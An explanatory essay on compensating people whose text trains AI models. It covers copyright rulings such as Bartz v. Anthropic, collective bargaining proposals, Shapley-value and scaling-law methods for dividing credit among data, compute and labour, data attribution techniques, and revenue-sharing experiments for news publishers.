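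That announcement, from March 2026, treats Amodei as the memo's author, but RadicalxChange says in a later essay that it doesn't know who wrote the memo. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) made much of the evidence public but doesn't settle who the author was. It lists exhibits under short labels such as "Amodei Email" and "Memo on Visions", and no label matches the memo's title. The later account seems safer, because margin notes are more often a reader's than an author's. RadicalxChange wrote both accounts and campaigns for this kind of payment, so the memo may contain stronger doubts than the ones the group quotes.

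According to RadicalxChange, no AI company has adopted or publicly proposed the plan in the five years since. Anthropic instead defends its training as fair use in its share prospectus, as ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*.

### Why one lab won't pay alone

Suppose two labs sell equally good models for $10 per million tokens, and each makes a profit of 50 cents. If one lab gives contributors 5% of its revenue, it loses its whole profit. If it raises its price to cover the payments, customers can switch to the other lab, which trained on the same web pages for free. A law that made both labs pay would remove that disadvantage. Both would then probably charge more, so much of the contributors' money would come from AI users, as with a token tax.

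Individual contributors have little power to make a lab pay. If a hundred people have each posted a good explanation of how to repair the same boiler, and a lab would pay up to $10,000 to have at least one explanation, the lab loses nothing when any one person refuses to let it use theirs. Each explanation's marginal product is therefore zero, even though the hundred together are worth $10,000. Labs have also usually copied the work already.

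Anthropic made a similar point in a court case brought by music publishers. In its September filing, described in PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), it argued that training a general-purpose model required essentially all publicly available text, and that it collected song lyrics only as a by-product. If so, Anthropic could have done without almost any one supplier of text, but not without all of them together.

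### Bargaining together

If the hundred people negotiated as a group, they could ask for as much as $10,000, or $100 each. In 2018 Lanier and Weyl proposed organisations that would bargain for their members this way. But American antitrust law generally forbids competing sellers from agreeing on a price, and RadicalxChange thinks the risk of breaking it stops creators from organising.

It proposes that Congress create a narrow antitrust exemption so that qualifying groups of rights holders could form a body to bargain with the large AI developers. If the talks stalled, both sides would go to binding arbitration. The proposal follows the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which lets farmers sell through cooperatives. That law also allows the agriculture secretary to step in if a cooperative raises prices unduly. A data collective might need a similar check, since a group that controlled enough of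 the data would be a monopoly.

The idea has some support in Washington. The Trump administration's National AI Legislative Framework urges Congress to let rights holders negotiate together. A similar bill for news publishers, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, has repeatedly passed the Senate Judiciary Committee but never reached a vote of the full Senate.

An exemption alone might not achieve much. If ninety of the hundred boiler experts joined the group, the lab could use one of the other ten. Collectives would do better where the work is hard to replace, such as a specialist archive or fresh news reporting.

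They would also need something to withhold. RadicalxChange says the exemption doesn't depend on whether training is fair use. But if training is fair use, a lab with a lawful copy of somebody's work could train on it without paying. Creators could still charge for new work behind a paywall. For work already online, nearly all their bargaining power would come from the arbitration, which would amount to a legal duty to pay.

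### What the courts have decided

American copyright law allows people to use protected work without permission if the use is "fair". Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, he also allowed Anthropic to build a digital library by scanning printed books it had bought, because it didn't redistribute the scans. He did not allow the library it had built from pirated copies.

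Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, or about $1 trillion for seven million books. Anthropic cited that figure when it complained of "inordinate pressure" to settle, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025).

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors received final approval on 20 July 2026. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first payments went out in the week of 23 November, at $2,203.56 for each of nearly 450,000 works. This was about 70% of what each work will eventually receive. By default, the author and publisher of an ordinary trade book split the money equally. The court set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers (Law360, *Anthropic's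 $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*). Another 102 authors opted out and are suing separately, and Anthropic has asked the court to dismiss their case (PayAuthors, *Anthropic's reply*, 2026).

Anthropic paid roughly $3,000 per book because it had downloaded pirated copies, not because it had trained on them. Under the same ruling, it could have bought one copy of each book, scanned it and trained on it without owing the author anything more. Thomas Heldrup of the Danish Rights Alliance, quoted in PBS's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5B in landmark settlement*, thinks AI companies see such settlements as a price of doing business. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic would take in the settlement's $1.5 billion in about eight days.

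Other judges have ruled differently. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) compares *Bartz* with *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which the judge accepted Meta's training on pirated books as fair use. He stressed that the authors who sued might have won with better evidence.

ROSS Intelligence, an AI company, used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was not fair use. But the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* in The Rio Times (2026), so it is still an open question whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use.

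### A model in which both extremes fail

Dai and colleagues think neither free use nor strict property rights would work well. If labs can use people's work for free, people have less reason to produce it. Traffic to Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, fell significantly after tools like ChatGPT began answering the same questions. Dai and colleagues argue that strict rights would also leave creators with too little incentive, even if negotiating cost nothing.

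Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, an earlier draft of the same paper, set out the basic version. Users want the best answer to a question, X. Each creator produces

s = X + ε

where s is the creator's work and ε is its error. More effort makes the error smaller. Errors also overlap, because creators learn from the same sources. A single lab buys the work, pays for each unit of quality, and combines everything into its own estimate of X. If the law sets the price at zero, nobody produces anything. If creators have strict rights, the quality of the lab's output is half of what would be best for society.

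For example, suppose that producing k units of quality costs a creator k²/2 dollars, and that each unit is worth $10 to the lab. The best amount is ten units, since any further unit would cost more than $10 to produce. But a creator offered p dollars per unit will produce p units, so the lab makes (10 − p) × p dollars. The lab makes the most by offering $5 per unit, and the creator then produces only five units. If other people's work overlaps so much that each extra unit is worth only $4 to the lab, the best amount falls to four units, and the lab offers $2 per unit and gets two units.

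The overlap lowers the price in this example, but the lab halves it by being the only buyer. The reduction is exactly half only because the cost rises with the square of quality. The January draft attributes the low price to overlap alone in some passages, while the June version also attributes it to the lab's market power. If that power is the main problem, competition between labs could raise the price without a collective, provided creators could refuse to sell.

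Farboodi and colleagues then add a trend or prejudice, η, that creators share to different degrees:

s = X + βη + ε

A creator with a high β follows the crowd, and one with a β near zero is original. In this version, creators who follow the crowd do nearly as much work as would be best for society, while the most original do only about half as much as would be best. Low pay does little harm to conventional work, which is so repetitive that society would gain little from much more of it. But it discourages original creators from putting in the great deal of effort that would be best for society. Farboodi and colleagues call this the *originality penalty*.

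Dai and colleagues also warn of a long-run danger. As models improve, creators rely on them more and their work becomes more alike, so new models trained on that work get worse. So far, models have kept getting better. Labs can also train them on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming exercises, which should weaken the effect, at least in fields where such checks exist.

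The proposed remedy is an intermediary that would license everyone's work together, much as ASCAP and BMI license songs. It would charge labs a large fixed fee and a small fee for each extra unit of data. The January draft suggests paying each creator

(1 − τ)R + γσC

where R is what the lab's use of the work earns, τ is a tax on that revenue, σ is a score for originality, C is what the work cost to produce, and γ sets the size of the bonus.

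Suppose two writers each spend $1,000 on a piece. The conventional writer earns $3,000 from labs and scores 0.1 for originality, while the original writer earns $500 and scores 0.9. A 20% tax raises $700, which pays for the bonuses if γ is 0.7. The conventional writer ends up with $2,470 and the original writer with $1,030, just enough to cover the cost.

This works only if the intermediary can measure originality and writers can't fake it. Conventional writers would also outnumber original ones and might vote to abolish the bonus. Dai and colleagues assume an intermediary that knows everything it needs to and acts in creators' interests, and don't present it as a finished policy.

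### Who would get the money

For most people the payments would be small. Anthropic's adjusted profit is running at about $10 billion a year. If a tenth of that were shared equally among a billion people who have written something online, each would get $1 a year. If all AI profits reached a tenth of world output, the same share would give each person more than $1,000 a year, still far less than most wages in rich countries.

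RadicalxChange would tie payments to how much each kind of data improves a model instead of paying everyone equally. It would use rough estimates rather than an exact price for every item. Labs already attempt something similar, since the exhibits in *Bartz* include a financial model for valuing tokens from different sources. RadicalxChange's plan would pay some contributors well but leave most people with even less than an equal share.

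Much of the money might go to publishers and platforms. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to companies that gather other people's work, while documented royalties to creators rounded to zero. A textbook authors' association has complained that the *Bartz* settlement's process for disputed claims favours publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026).

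RadicalxChange replies that payments based on how much a work measurably improves a model wouldn't concentrate among big publishers. But better measurement doesn't change who owns the rights, so a publisher that owns a thousand useful textbooks would still receive the payments for them. Authors would need a guaranteed share, like the half that trade book authors get by default in the settlement.

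Payments could also protect the largest labs from competition. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) reports that some data deals already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which Anthropic can afford far more easily than a start-up can. The memo's plan largely avoids this problem, because a lab that shares profits owes nothing until it makes a profit. The intermediary's large fixed fee would make the problem worse unless small labs paid less.

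People who supplied no data would get nothing. A broad definition of data labour would cover almost everyone who has used a search engine, but it would divide the same money among more people. It would still exclude people who have never been online, many of them among the world's poorest, and children born after the models were trained. RadicalxChange would include them through its separate plan for public ownership.

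## Whether credit can be divided among data, compute and labour

Any plan to give contributors a share of a model's earnings has to determine how much of those earnings came from data. The rest came from chips, engineers and their methods, and none of these would have earned much alone.

### Three claims on the same $90

Suppose a model earns $90 and needs data, compute and labour to earn anything. Without the data it would earn nothing, so data's marginal contribution is $90. The same is true of compute and of labour, so the three marginal contributions add up to $270, three times what there is to share.

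This is the *adding-up problem*. None of the three claims is false. They overlap because each one counts the same $90.

The best-known way to make the claims fit is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds. Then take the average over every order in which they could arrive:

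φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(Pᵢ and i) − v(Pᵢ)]

Here φᵢ is the credit for contributor i, Pᵢ is the group that arrived before i, and v is the value a group can produce. The sum covers all n! orders in which n contributors can arrive.

Three inputs can be added in six orders. Data comes last in two of them, and it adds value only in those two, because the $90 is produced only when all three inputs are present. Its credit is therefore two sixths of $90, or $30. Compute and labour each get $30 by the same reasoning.

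*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions that only this rule meets in full. The credits add up to the whole value. Contributors who would add the same amount to every group get equal credit. A contributor who never adds anything gets nothing. If the value comes from two sources, such as subscriptions and advertising, each contributor's credit for the total is the sum of their credits for the two sources.

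But each contributor's share depends on who else is included. Suppose a second company offers identical compute, and the model needs only one of the two. A compute supplier now adds value only if it arrives after data and labour but before its rival, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders. Each compute supplier gets $7.50, while data and labour get $37.50 each.

With one compute supplier again, the data could be split between two owners, one with the questions from a forum and one with the answers. If the model needs both, there are four essential contributors, and each gets $22.50.

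| Contributors | Data | Compute | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier of each | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Two interchangeable compute suppliers | $37.50 | $15 ($7.50 each) | $37.50 |
| Two essential data suppliers | $45 ($22.50 each) | $22.50 | $22.50 |

The model and its earnings are the same in every row. The two compute suppliers could double their combined credit by merging, whereas the two data owners would lose a third of theirs by merging.

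The counting matters even more with a hundred writers. Together they get about $88 of the $90 if the model needs all of them, but only about two cents if any one of them would be enough. Text from the web falls somewhere between these two cases.

Another objection, from Zheng and colleagues, is that some orders of arrival make no sense. Suppose a lab has an AI system paraphrase a textbook, and a model trained on either text or both would be worth $60. The Shapley value gives each text $30, although the paraphrase couldn't exist without the book. Zheng and colleagues group contributions by when they enter production, credit each group with what it adds to the earlier ones, and use the Shapley value only within a group. The book then gets $60 and the paraphrase nothing. In their experiments, ignoring the order of production shifted credit from useful original data to redundant copies.

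This works well for copies, but it can go badly wrong for the $90 model. If the text comes first, then the chips, then the engineers, the engineers get all $90, because nothing has any value until they arrive. Putting all three in one group restores the even split, so somebody still has to decide which inputs count as arriving together.

### When marginal products add up

Firms pay for chips and staff without averaging over orders of arrival. If a firm has *constant returns to scale*, meaning that doubling all the inputs doubles the output, then paying every unit of every input its marginal product uses up exactly what the firm produces.

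Suppose a firm's output is the square root of the product of its chips and workers. With 100 of each, it produces 100 units. One more chip adds about half a unit, and so does one more worker. If the firm pays half a unit for each chip and each worker, the payments total 100 units, which is its entire output.

Now suppose the firm uses a model trained on a library of text. It can double its output by buying another 100 chips, hiring another 100 workers and running a second copy of the model, without a second library. Paying chips and workers their marginal products therefore still uses up all the output. But more text would make the model better, so text has a marginal product too. If 1% more text would raise output by 0.2%, paying for the text at its marginal product would take another 20% of output, bringing the total to 120%.

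Data causes this trouble because any number of firms can use it at once without using it up. *The Economics of AI Training Data* cites earlier work in which Jones and Tonetti showed that this property leads to increasing returns. It proposes giving data its own place in the formula for output,

Y = f(K, L, D, A)

where K is capital, including compute, L is labour, D is data and A is technology, including algorithms. It leaves f unspecified and counts data's contribution to production among the open problems. Algorithms raise the same difficulty as data, because a lab that finds a better training method can use it on every chip it owns.

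Some economic models avoid the problem by assumption. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) assumes that the exponents on the inputs to an AI model's quality add up to at most one, so the inputs' marginal products never add up to more than the total. That may be reasonable for the quality of a single model, which improves less with each doubling of inputs, but it is less reasonable for earnings, since a lab can sell a finished model to any number of customers.

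When the marginal products of all the inputs add up to more than the output, at least one input must get less than its marginal product. A lab with some market power can pay less for chips and staff than they add to output, and spend the difference on data and research. Or it can use the data without paying for it, as labs mostly have.

### What scaling laws measure

Labs have their own formulas for how models improve. A *scaling law* predicts a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text, from its size and the amount of text it trains on. A widely used version, known as Chinchilla, is

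Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of text. E is a minimum that no increase in N or D can lower. Researchers estimate the other constants by training many models.

The formula seems to let us compare data with everything else. Suppose a model's limited size adds 0.1 to its loss, limited text adds another 0.1, and both exponents are 0.3. Doubling either the text or the model's size would then cut the loss by about 0.019.

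The even split between model size and data results from how a lab divides its compute budget, so it doesn't show that data deserves half the credit. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the amount of training data (D), so doubling either one doubles the compute. A lab that wants the lowest loss for its budget will adjust the two until 1% more of each helps equally, whatever the constants in the loss formula are. The formula has no separate term for compute, and a longer training run uses both more text and more chips, so the formula can't separate the credit due to data from the credit due to compute.

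The Chinchilla formula also treats all text alike. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) points out that such laws value data only by its size, so a page of spam counts as much as a page of a chemistry textbook. A survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), describes a version in which the mix of sources affects only the floor E. Better text then lowers the loss without changing how much the model gains from additional text, so calculating data's share from those gains would give the better text no extra credit.

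A lower loss also doesn't always mean a more valuable model. After learning to predict text, a model goes through *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses from the first stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a larger gap between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149.

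Loss can also fall faster than capabilities improve. Radar Digital reports an estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, while their capabilities have not sped up to match. A scaling law for loss would miss most of what o3 gained over GPT-4o and might overstate what OpenAI's models gained in 2026.

### Pricing data from the lab's own recipe

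In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need* (2026), Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez argue that scaling laws are still good enough to set prices. They respond to the objection that valuing each piece of data would cost most of what the data earns. Labs, they say, already produce the two things needed to do this whenever they train a model. One is the *data mixture*, the proportions in which the lab blends its sources, which indicates how much each source is worth relative to the others. The other is the scaling law, which they combine with economic theory to find what share of the model's value belongs to data as a whole.

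Suppose a lab has a news archive of 10 billion tokens and a forum of 100 billion. It draws 30 billion tokens from each, so it uses the average article three times and skips most of the forum. If the model is worth $1 billion and data's share is 20%, the two sources split $200 million equally. Per token, the news archive earns ten times as much as the forum.

This requires few resources, and the mixture is better evidence of what a lab's data is worth than the lab's public statements, because a lab that chose a bad mixture would get a worse model. But the proportions depend on what the lab is trying to build. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) defines the best mixture as the one that minimises loss on a chosen target, for a given model size and amount of text. A lab building a coding assistant would draw more from a programming forum and less from the news, so the forum's answers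 would earn more even though they hadn't changed.

The mixture also shows what a little more of each source would add, but not how much the lab would lose if a source disappeared, since that depends on whether another archive covers the same events. If payments were based on the mixture, labs would have a reason to shift it towards text they owned or had generated themselves.

The size of data's overall share is harder to defend. In the previous example, 1% more text raises output by 0.2%, which suggests a share of 20%. But the shares for chips and workers already add up to 100%, so scaling all three down to fit would leave data with about 17%. On a $1 billion model, the two figures differ by $33 million, and no experiment could show which is right.

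A market can function despite that sort of arbitrariness. Authors and publishers split the *Bartz* settlement equally by default, and nobody had to prove that a publisher does exactly half the work. Weyl and Castro Fernandez's method could give negotiators a similar starting point, as long as labs let outsiders check the mixture.

### Algorithms, staff and chips

The best models of 2026 differ from those of 2023 in many ways, so researchers have tried to work out which changes mattered. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one publicly known training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave the same improvement as 12 times more compute, and better model designs the same as 3.7 times more.

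Even with these two numbers, the division of credit depends on the method. Data gets 76% if credit is proportional to the multiples, or 66% if it is proportional to the number of doublings (3.6 for data and 1.9 for design).

It is also unclear who should receive the share credited to data. The newer collections were better partly because they covered more of the web, and partly because engineers had got better at extracting and filtering text. A forum answer from 2012 might be in both the 2019 and 2025 collections. The gain from removing the junk around it came from the engineers' work, but the experiment's estimate for data includes that gain.

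Patel and Han's models were also tiny. The largest used 10^19 operations, and leading labs' training runs can be more than a million times larger. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help very little at small scale and much more at large scale. If so, the experiment probably understates how much the largest models have gained from better designs.

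In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because labs need it to find out which ideas work.

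Kaplan's view may be closer to Patel and Han's than it looks, because researchers often use "algorithmic progress" to mean anything that gets more out of the same compute, which would include better data filtering.

His claim is also about growth, and what explains growth can be very different from what a model needs. Suppose a model's value is the product of its algorithms, compute and text. Over three years the algorithms become four times as good, compute doubles and the text stays the same, so the value rises eightfold. Two of the three doublings came from algorithms, one from compute and none from text, yet the model would still be worthless without the text. The programmer from the forum gets no credit if it is divided by contribution to growth, but shares in a third of it if it is divided equally among the three things the model needs.

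Labs don't get a separate bill for algorithms, either. They pay the staff who invent them and the owners of the chips used in experiments, but they also use published ideas for free. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and other labs have built on it since. In that respect, researchers who publish are in much the same position as people who post on forums.

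Cost breakdowns are based on actual payments, but payments are a poor measure of contribution. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar on compute and 10 cents on staff, so dividing credit by spending would give compute nearly six times as much as staff. Compute's figure had risen by a fifth in three months, from 48 cents, because of expensive short-notice rentals, though chips had not become that much more important to Claude. Spending on free web text is zero, which reflects the law and the writers' weak bargaining position more than the text's usefulness.

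### Work done by AI

AI models now do some of the work of building their successors. Companies record the cost of this work as spending on compute rather than wages, so as AI takes over research from people, a cost breakdown would show labour contributing less and compute contributing more, even if the same research was getting done.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 trying to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the pace had risen by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic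 in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% leaves out the extra compute Anthropic would have put into experiments. He uses a formula in which

Progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

with labour including the work of both people and AI. Suppose AI doubles the amount of research labour, and the lab doubles its research compute so that it can test the additional ideas. Progress doubles. Counted first, AI raises it from 1 to 1.46 and gets 46% of the gain. Counted second, after compute has raised it to 1.37, AI gets 63%. The Shapley value averages the two and gives AI about 55%. Applied to METR's 80%, that leaves AI with 44% of the acceleration and gives research compute 36%.

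One could also credit AI with the full 80%. If the lab bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, the chips' contribution is a result of AI too. Tadepalli's way of counting suits his question, which is whether limits on research compute would slow a lab down. Someone asking what would happen if Anthropic's staff lost access to Claude should attribute the chips' contribution to AI.

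The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance explains why Anthropic's pace of progress doubled in late 2025. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he points out that OpenAI's pace had also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. He suggests that Anthropic's doubling may be the same improvement arriving later. If he is right, much of the credit would belong to a training method rather than to AI assistance.

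Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on how credit for faster progress is divided. Progress must be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI doing the research rather than to more compute or other inputs. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Outsiders could check that more easily if labs regularly published the figures Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which include how much of the research AI performs and how the lab divides its compute.

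None of this settles who should be paid for the AI's part. The model can't spend money, so its credit would presumably pass to the people who made it, including those whose text it was trained on. Suppose writers get a third of the credit for the first model, and half the credit for each later model goes to the one before it, with the rest going to new chips and staff. The writers' share falls to a sixth for the second model, a twelfth for the third, and less than a tenth of 1% for the tenth. Yet if the tenth model could never have existed without their text, their share under the Shapley value could still be a third.

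Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, propose a compromise for AI-generated images. They divide credit among the training images, the original model, the effort of adapting it and the user's prompt, and they shrink each contribution according to how many stages separate it from the finished picture. Their formula multiplies a contribution by about 0.90 if it is one stage back and by about 0.80 if it is three stages back. They chose the rates that best matched people's judgments of who had contributed what. The resulting shares agree with human judgment better than those from other methods, partly because they were tuned to do so.

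### Whether contribution earns payment

The American economist John Bates Clark argued in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899) that workers and owners of capital in a competitive market each earn what they create. If he was right, such a market would be fair as well as efficient, and a programmer could demand her marginal product as something she had made.

Clark's argument requires marginal products to add up to the whole, which they don't when data and algorithms are reusable. The argument has trouble even when they do add up. In the $90 example, the first compute supplier's credit fell from $30 to $7.50 because a rival appeared, though the first supplier provided the same chips and did the same work as before. If people deserve payment for what they do, it is odd that the amount depends so heavily on who else can do it.

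An input's contribution also differs from its owner's. Chips perform the calculations, while the owner saved money, chose to invest it in chips and risked losing it. The owner may deserve a reward for that, but neither the Shapley value nor a scaling law shows that the reward should equal the value of everything the chips made possible.

Friedrich Hayek defended markets as firmly as Clark did, but he didn't justify market incomes by desert. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argued that these incomes reflect the value of people's services to others, not their moral merit, and that a free society shouldn't try to pay for merit. People learn from prices what is worth doing, so on this view the reason to pay for data is to get more good data.

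Weyl and Castro Fernandez also think creators would gain more from a market that pays them from now on than from compensation for past use, and that labs would gain a reliable supply of new work. Such a market needs a price that persuades people to keep writing, but it doesn't need to divide a model's whole value. It offers little to the programmer, who has already written her answers and didn't expect to be paid for them. She would have to argue that taking part in something valuable entitles her to a share even when paying her would change nobody's behaviour.

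Many people find that argument convincing in ordinary cases. If two friends restore an old boat for fun and one of them later sells it for $20,000, most people would think the other should get some of the money. An equal split would probably seem fair, and nobody would need to know exactly how much work each had done. With a billion contributors who never met, an equal split begins to look like a payment to everyone, and it would be simpler to include the people who wrote nothing than to exclude them.

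The argument from contribution also weakens as AI does more of the work. If models largely build their successors, less and less of the value will come from anything a living person did. Writers, engineers and shareholders could then all claim less for their contribution, and shareholders would have to rely on having bought their shares lawfully.

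## What data is worth, by test and by price

Negotiators can agree on a price for data without agreeing on what anyone deserves, but they need a figure to start from. The available figures for a million tokens of text range from about $1 to about $30,000. Some are based on the cost of writing the text again, and others on what buyers have paid. Another approach sets prices aside and tests how much worse a model performs without the text.

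### Training a model without the data

The simplest test is *leave-one-out*. A lab trains a model on everything, trains it again without one source, and compares the two.

Suppose a model scores 74 points after training on two news archives and a programming forum. Either archive alone adds 40 points, but together they add only 44 because they cover the same events. The forum adds 30 points regardless of the other data. Removing one archive lowers the score by 4 points, so leave-one-out credits each archive with 4 points and the forum with 30, leaving 36 of the 74 points uncredited.

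*Data Shapley* applies the Shapley value to training data. An archive adds 40 points if it arrives before the other archive and 4 if it arrives after, so each gets the average, 22. The forum still gets 30, and the credits add up to 74. Leave-one-out is better for a lab deciding whether to drop one archive, but Data Shapley is better for dividing royalties.

Leave-one-out and exact Data Shapley are both far too expensive to run on a large model. Leave-one-out takes an extra training run for every source, so if a run costs $50 million, testing 100 sources costs $5 billion. Exact Data Shapley requires training a model on every combination of sources, and 100 sources have more than 10^30 combinations. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual shortcut, which is to add the sources in random orders, average what each one contributes, and cut an order short once more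 data hardly changes the result. With 100 sources, 64 orders could still take up to 6,400 training runs.

Sun and colleagues reduce the number of calculations by grouping data sources. With 100 sources in ten groups of ten, they calculate credit inside one group while treating each of the other nine groups as a single source. That leaves 19 contributors and about 524,000 combinations for each group. They also train a second model to predict the credits, so that a new question doesn't require retraining. They tested the method on collections of images. Nobody could train a large language model once for each of 524,000 combinations.

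*Influence functions* avoid retraining altogether. They estimate how a model's error on a test, V, would change if one training document, z, counted slightly more:

Influence = −∇L(V)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the error, and ∇L shows how it responds to small changes in the model's parameters. H describes how the error curves around the parameters' current values. If similar parameter changes reduce the error on both the document and the test, training on the document should help with the test. For a model with 100 billion parameters, H has 10^22 entries, so anyone using the method at that scale has to approximate. Sun and colleagues also point out that such methods make strong assumptions about training that large models don't satisfy, such as an error surface without separate valleys.

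Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, used all three methods on a simple text classifier because they considered direct measurement on a full-scale language model "prohibitively expensive". In several subject areas, sources with higher influence scores tended to have lower measured usefulness. Xu and colleagues suspect that their training set was too small. The sign convention may also explain some of the reversal, because their printed formula gives a negative score to a helpful document, which lowers the error. Leave-one-out scores agreed well with measured usefulness, but both came from the same classifier, so the agreement doesn't show that the ranking would hold for a large model.

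*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) calls data attribution "still largely unsolved". Outsiders can hardly attempt it for commercial models, because the companies don't disclose their training data.

### Paying for the facts in an answer

Text that a model looks up while answering a question is easier to trace than text it was trained on. *Enabling Fair Revenue Sharing for Data Providers in GenAI Systems* argues for paying providers according to what they measurably contribute to answers, instead of through one-time licences. Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, tested how such payments might work for news. Several of them work at Microsoft, which announced a marketplace for publishers' content in February 2026 and would be one of the buyers.

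Researchers collected about 2,000 questions about the war between Iran and the United States that people typed into a major search engine during one hour in June 2026. A language model split the articles that the answers drew on into separate facts and comments, then matched those that appeared in more than one place. On average, 22 publishers had carried each fact or comment that an answer cited.

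Mobius and colleagues compared three ways to divide the money for each answer. An equal split pays everyone who published an item. A first-publication rule pays only whoever published it first. A completion rule pays a publisher for supplying the last missing piece of a full answer, so it mostly rewards publishers who have something nobody else has.

| | Equal split | First to publish | Completing the answer |
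|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 publishers' share | 50.1% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Publishers paid nothing | 0% | 34.6% | 12.3% |
| Share of established news organisations | 42% | 46–50% | 50% |

All three rules are Shapley values, but one values a group of publishers by the share of the answer's items it could supply, another by the share it published first, and the third by whether it could supply the whole answer. So two people can both want to use the Shapley value and still disagree about nearly a fifth of the money going to the top fifty.

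An equal split disadvantages original reporting, because a scoop earns less the more widely others copy it. About 35 publishers carried the average cited news fact, compared with six for the average comment. Under the first-publication rule, one large news organisation's share rises from 0.6% to 4.7%. But more than a third of the publishers that had carried a cited item would get nothing and would have little reason to join the marketplace.

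The first-publication rule also requires knowing which outlet published first. Only a third of the established organisations' articles carried an exact time. One specialised website rose from 95th place to 4th, and Mobius and colleagues believe this was because its recorded times sort early, not because it broke the news. Even accurate times can't show whether the second outlet to publish a fact copied it or found it independently, and that outlet receives nothing under the rule either way.

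Another weakness of the completion rule is that an outlet can lose most of its payment when a second outlet carries a fact that only the first had. An equal split between 22 publishers barely changes when a 23rd appears.

Sampling works much better here than it does for training data, because the software only has to look up who published what. With 200 random orders per question, sampling misallocated about 0.6% of the money compared with an exact equal split. But the lookup has to cover every publisher. When Mobius and colleagues considered only the articles retrieved for each question, 86% of the cited items seemed to have a single source, and all the rules produced almost identical payments.

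The study divides a pool of money without estimating how large the pool should be. Its data also come from a single, heavily covered news story, where copying was probably more common than usual.

### The cost of writing it again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They deliberately keep the estimate low by assuming that writers produce 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel costs $150 and a million words about $2,140.

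The text still costs at least ten times as much as training the model in every case, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten organisations that train language models. It exceeded a tenth of annual revenue for eight of them and all of it for three.

Writing costs far more than this method estimates. It puts the cost of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but the publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing a copy.

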